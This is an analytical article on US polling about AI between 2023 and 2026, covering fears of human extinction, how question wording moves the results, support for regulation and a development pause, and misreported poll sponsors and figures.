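Concern fell by 9 points and then rose by 8, so it ended almost where it began. The margins of error were ±4 points in 2025 and ±3.8 in 2026, so the margin for the difference between the two polls is √(4² + 3.8²), or about 5.5 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise or the earlier fall. But the series has no polls between April 2023 and March 2025, so it can't show when concern was lowest.

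The preceding questions may have affected the answers. In the published 2026 list, the extinction question comes right after one about whether people trust military leaders or AI more with decisions about deadly force. In the 2025 list, it follows a question about lost jobs. But two YouGov polls from April 2023 suggest that order matters little here. In the first, YouGov asked about extinction after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". In the second, it moved the "profound risks" question later, also asked about eight other causes of extinction, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. The total was 46% in both polls.

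Other pollsters also found attitudes to AI worsening between 2025 and 2026. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Semafor reported that in polling by Bentley University and Gallup, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, after two years in which attitudes had improved. YouGov's figures show much the same fall and rise.

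The trend after the spring of 2026 is less clear. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found in *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* that general views of AI were stable later that year, although opposition to data centers in people's own areas had risen 12 points to 61%. The title of YouGov's article about a September *Economist* poll, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), suggests instead that concern was growing.

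Between YouGov's 2025 and 2026 polls, the share of respondents expecting AI to have "very negative" effects on society rose from 17% to 24%. Growing belief in superhuman AI doesn't seem to explain this rise in concern, because the share who thought AI was already more intelligent than people, or likely to become so, fell from 60% to 54% over the same period.

Confidence in AI changed more within each party than in the public as a whole. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest was 46% in August 2026, almost unchanged from late 2024, but had fallen from 56% to 44% among Democrats and risen from 45% to 56% among Republicans. This may be why Republicans were the more pessimistic party in Yahoo's October 2025 poll, while liberals were more worried than conservatives in YouGov's September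 2026 survey.

The closest earlier match for Yahoo's 53% is from YouGov's second poll of April 2023, in which 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. The 9-point gap does not show a trend, because YouGov asked about AI alongside eight other causes and offered "impossible" as an answer, and Yahoo did neither. People also used the word "likely" loosely in 2023, when 62% applied it to an act of God ending the human race and 25% to an alien invasion doing so.

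### How wording moves the figure

In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. A month later, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% saw AI as a risk to humanity. Opinion is unlikely to have moved 15 points in a month. The Reuters/Ipsos statement is easier to agree with, because a risk to humanity could be small or fall well short of extinction.

The table compares those two results with others from 2023 and 2026. Monmouth University's figure comes from AI Impacts' *The public supports regulating AI for safety*. The figure from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, comes from *Poll* (2023), on the website of the radio station WIOD. The September 2026 result is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The lowest figure is from a poll for *The Economist*, in which YouGov adapted a statement by the AI researcher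 Eliezer Yudkowsky without naming him.

| Sponsor and date | View of AI | Share holding it |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concerned that it will end the human race | 46% |
| Monmouth, early 2023 | Could eventually pose an existential threat | 55% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | Poses a risk to humanity | 61% |
| AI Policy Institute, August 2023 | Could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
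| *The Economist*, May–June 2026 | If anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die | 22% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Concerned that it will end the human race | 45% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |

Within 2026, the figures differ by 51 points. Some of that may be real change between spring and autumn, but most of it must come from how the questions were worded. Agreeing with Yudkowsky's statement requires near certainty, while agreeing with a question that uses "could" or "potential" requires very little. Yahoo's 53% falls inside this range, so it can look low or high depending on which poll it is compared with.

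Just naming a cause can raise the share of people who say they are concerned. In April 2023, YouGov found 43% of people concerned about the end of the human race before it mentioned any cause. It then asked about nuclear weapons ending the human race, and 66% were concerned, although logically nobody should worry more about one cause than about all causes combined.

### Early support for regulation and a pause

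Americans supported AI regulation before most of them had heard of chatbots. AI Impacts cites a 2017 Morning Consult survey in which 71% agreed there should be national regulations on AI. In May 2023, the week after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for new rules, *The Economist* polled 1,500 adult citizens. YouGov (2023) reported that nearly three quarters thought the government should regulate AI somewhat or heavily, while 8% wanted no regulation and 20% weren't sure.

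That August, the AI Policy Institute published a poll of 1,001 registered voters, also conducted by YouGov. Voicebot, a technology news site, reported in *Most Americans Want Federal AI Regulation* (2023) that 72% preferred to slow AI development. Fewer, 56%, supported a federal agency to regulate AI, while 14% opposed one, leaving about 30% with no clear view. Monmouth found almost the same support, 55%, for an agency modelled on the one that approves drugs.

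YouGov asked about a pause in April 2023, after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for one. In its first poll, 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The question mentioned the letter and its signatories' fears but not the arguments against a pause, so in the second poll YouGov showed each of three versions of the question to a random third of the sample.

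| Version of the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Original, with the letter's warning | 61% | 19% |
| Letter's warning and critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. But only about 330 people answered each version, so the margin of error was at least 5 points and the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. With the original wording, support also fell from 69% in the first poll to 61% in the second. By then YouGov had moved the question and limited the sample to citizens, and the letter was no longer fresh news. Any of these changes could explain the drop. Still, a clear majority supported a pause even after reading the critics' argument.

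### Views on pace and regulation in 2025 and 2026

Around two thirds of Americans said in 2026 that AI was moving too fast. The table combines Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) with two *Economist* polls. YouGov (2026) reported the first *Economist* poll in May.

| Sponsor and dates, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No view given |
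|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| *The Economist*, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| *The Economist*, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |

The apparent 6-point fall between the two *Economist* polls is probably due to different answer options. In the first poll, the three answers add up to 100%, so people apparently had no "not sure" option. In the second, 12% chose none of the three. Among those who chose one, 74% said AI was advancing too quickly (65/88), slightly more than in the first poll. The same calculation for Pew gives 75%.

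By October the figure was 64% in a poll by the AP-NORC Center, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Pew and AP-NORC both use panels recruited by random selection, so this result does not depend on YouGov's volunteer panel. The parties also broadly agreed. In the second *Economist* poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said "too quickly".

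In three of its own polls, YouGov used consistent wording to ask whether AI should have more regulation, less, or no change. The middle column comes from YouGov's *AI Uses* (2025).

| Regulation of AI | March 2025 | April 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much more | 41% | 38% | 48% |
| Somewhat more | 30% | 35% | 27% |
| No change | 10% | 11% | 9% |
| Somewhat or much less | 5% | 6% | 4% |
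| Not sure | 14% | 10% | 11% |

The total share wanting more regulation rose from 71% to 75%, which is within the margin of error. The share wanting "much more" rose by more than chance would usually produce, so people who already favoured regulation seem to want more of it than before.

Polls by sponsors with very different politics find majority support for caution or regulation. For Fox News, Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported that 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, found that 77% considered it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

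The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found just under two thirds of adults in favour of an immediate pause until developers can prove safety. The sponsor's position is a reason for extra scrutiny, but the figure is close to what YouGov found with neutral wording in 2023. The proposed pause was also much stricter than a six-month pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports on a poll from September, suggests this support has a limit, since Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

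### Why "too quickly" isn't support for a law

A question about the pace of AI doesn't measure support for any particular remedy. People who think AI is advancing too quickly might want a pause, stricter liability for companies, voluntary restraint, or just more time to get used to it. They might also think a law would make things worse.

Many respondents doubt the government's ability to regulate AI. In the May 2026 poll for CBS News, 67% thought US government policy would not make sure that people use AI appropriately. Someone could expect this whether they support or oppose regulation. Doubt was much more common among Democrats (80%) than Republicans (47%), probably partly because of who was president. In an undated YouGov survey, *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, only 26% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and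 28% were confident that technology companies would develop it responsibly.

Respondents also agree less when a question is closer to an actual policy. In the 2026 YouGov poll in which 75% wanted more regulation, 31% supported the federal government blocking states from passing their own AI laws, 40% opposed it and 30% were not sure. The unsure share was nearly three times as large as it was for regulation in general. The 40% is hard to interpret because some of them may want tougher rules and others may simply favour states' rights.

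The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) shows a similar pattern. In February and March, 65% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but they were less agreed on who should take the lead: 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% didn't know. The preference for federal leadership is compatible with YouGov's result, because someone can want Washington to lead and still want states to be free to act.

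These polls are reasonable evidence that the public wants more regulation, but poor evidence of support for any particular bill. To measure that support, a poll would need to describe what the bill requires, who would enforce it and what it might cost.

### Lost sponsors and altered figures

The radio station WIOD described the AI Policy Institute's 2023 results as "a new poll from YouGov" without mentioning the institute. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), which reported the results first, named both the institute and YouGov. The omission matters because some readers would discount a poll on AI regulation if they knew that a think tank working on AI policy had commissioned it. It also makes the poll easy to confuse with Yahoo's July 2023 wave, which came only weeks earlier and had no questions on AI.

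News outlets also reported different figures from the institute's poll. The Hill reported that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development, in line with Voicebot's report, but the Washington Examiner gave 82%. Axios reported that 82% didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI, so the Examiner probably took its figure from the wrong question.

In April 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen still included the 72% figure in a collection of polls for campaigners, its *AI Polling Memo* (2026). The memo credits YouGov and the AI Policy Institute and gives the poll's date, so a careful reader can see who commissioned the poll and that the figure was more than two and a half years old.
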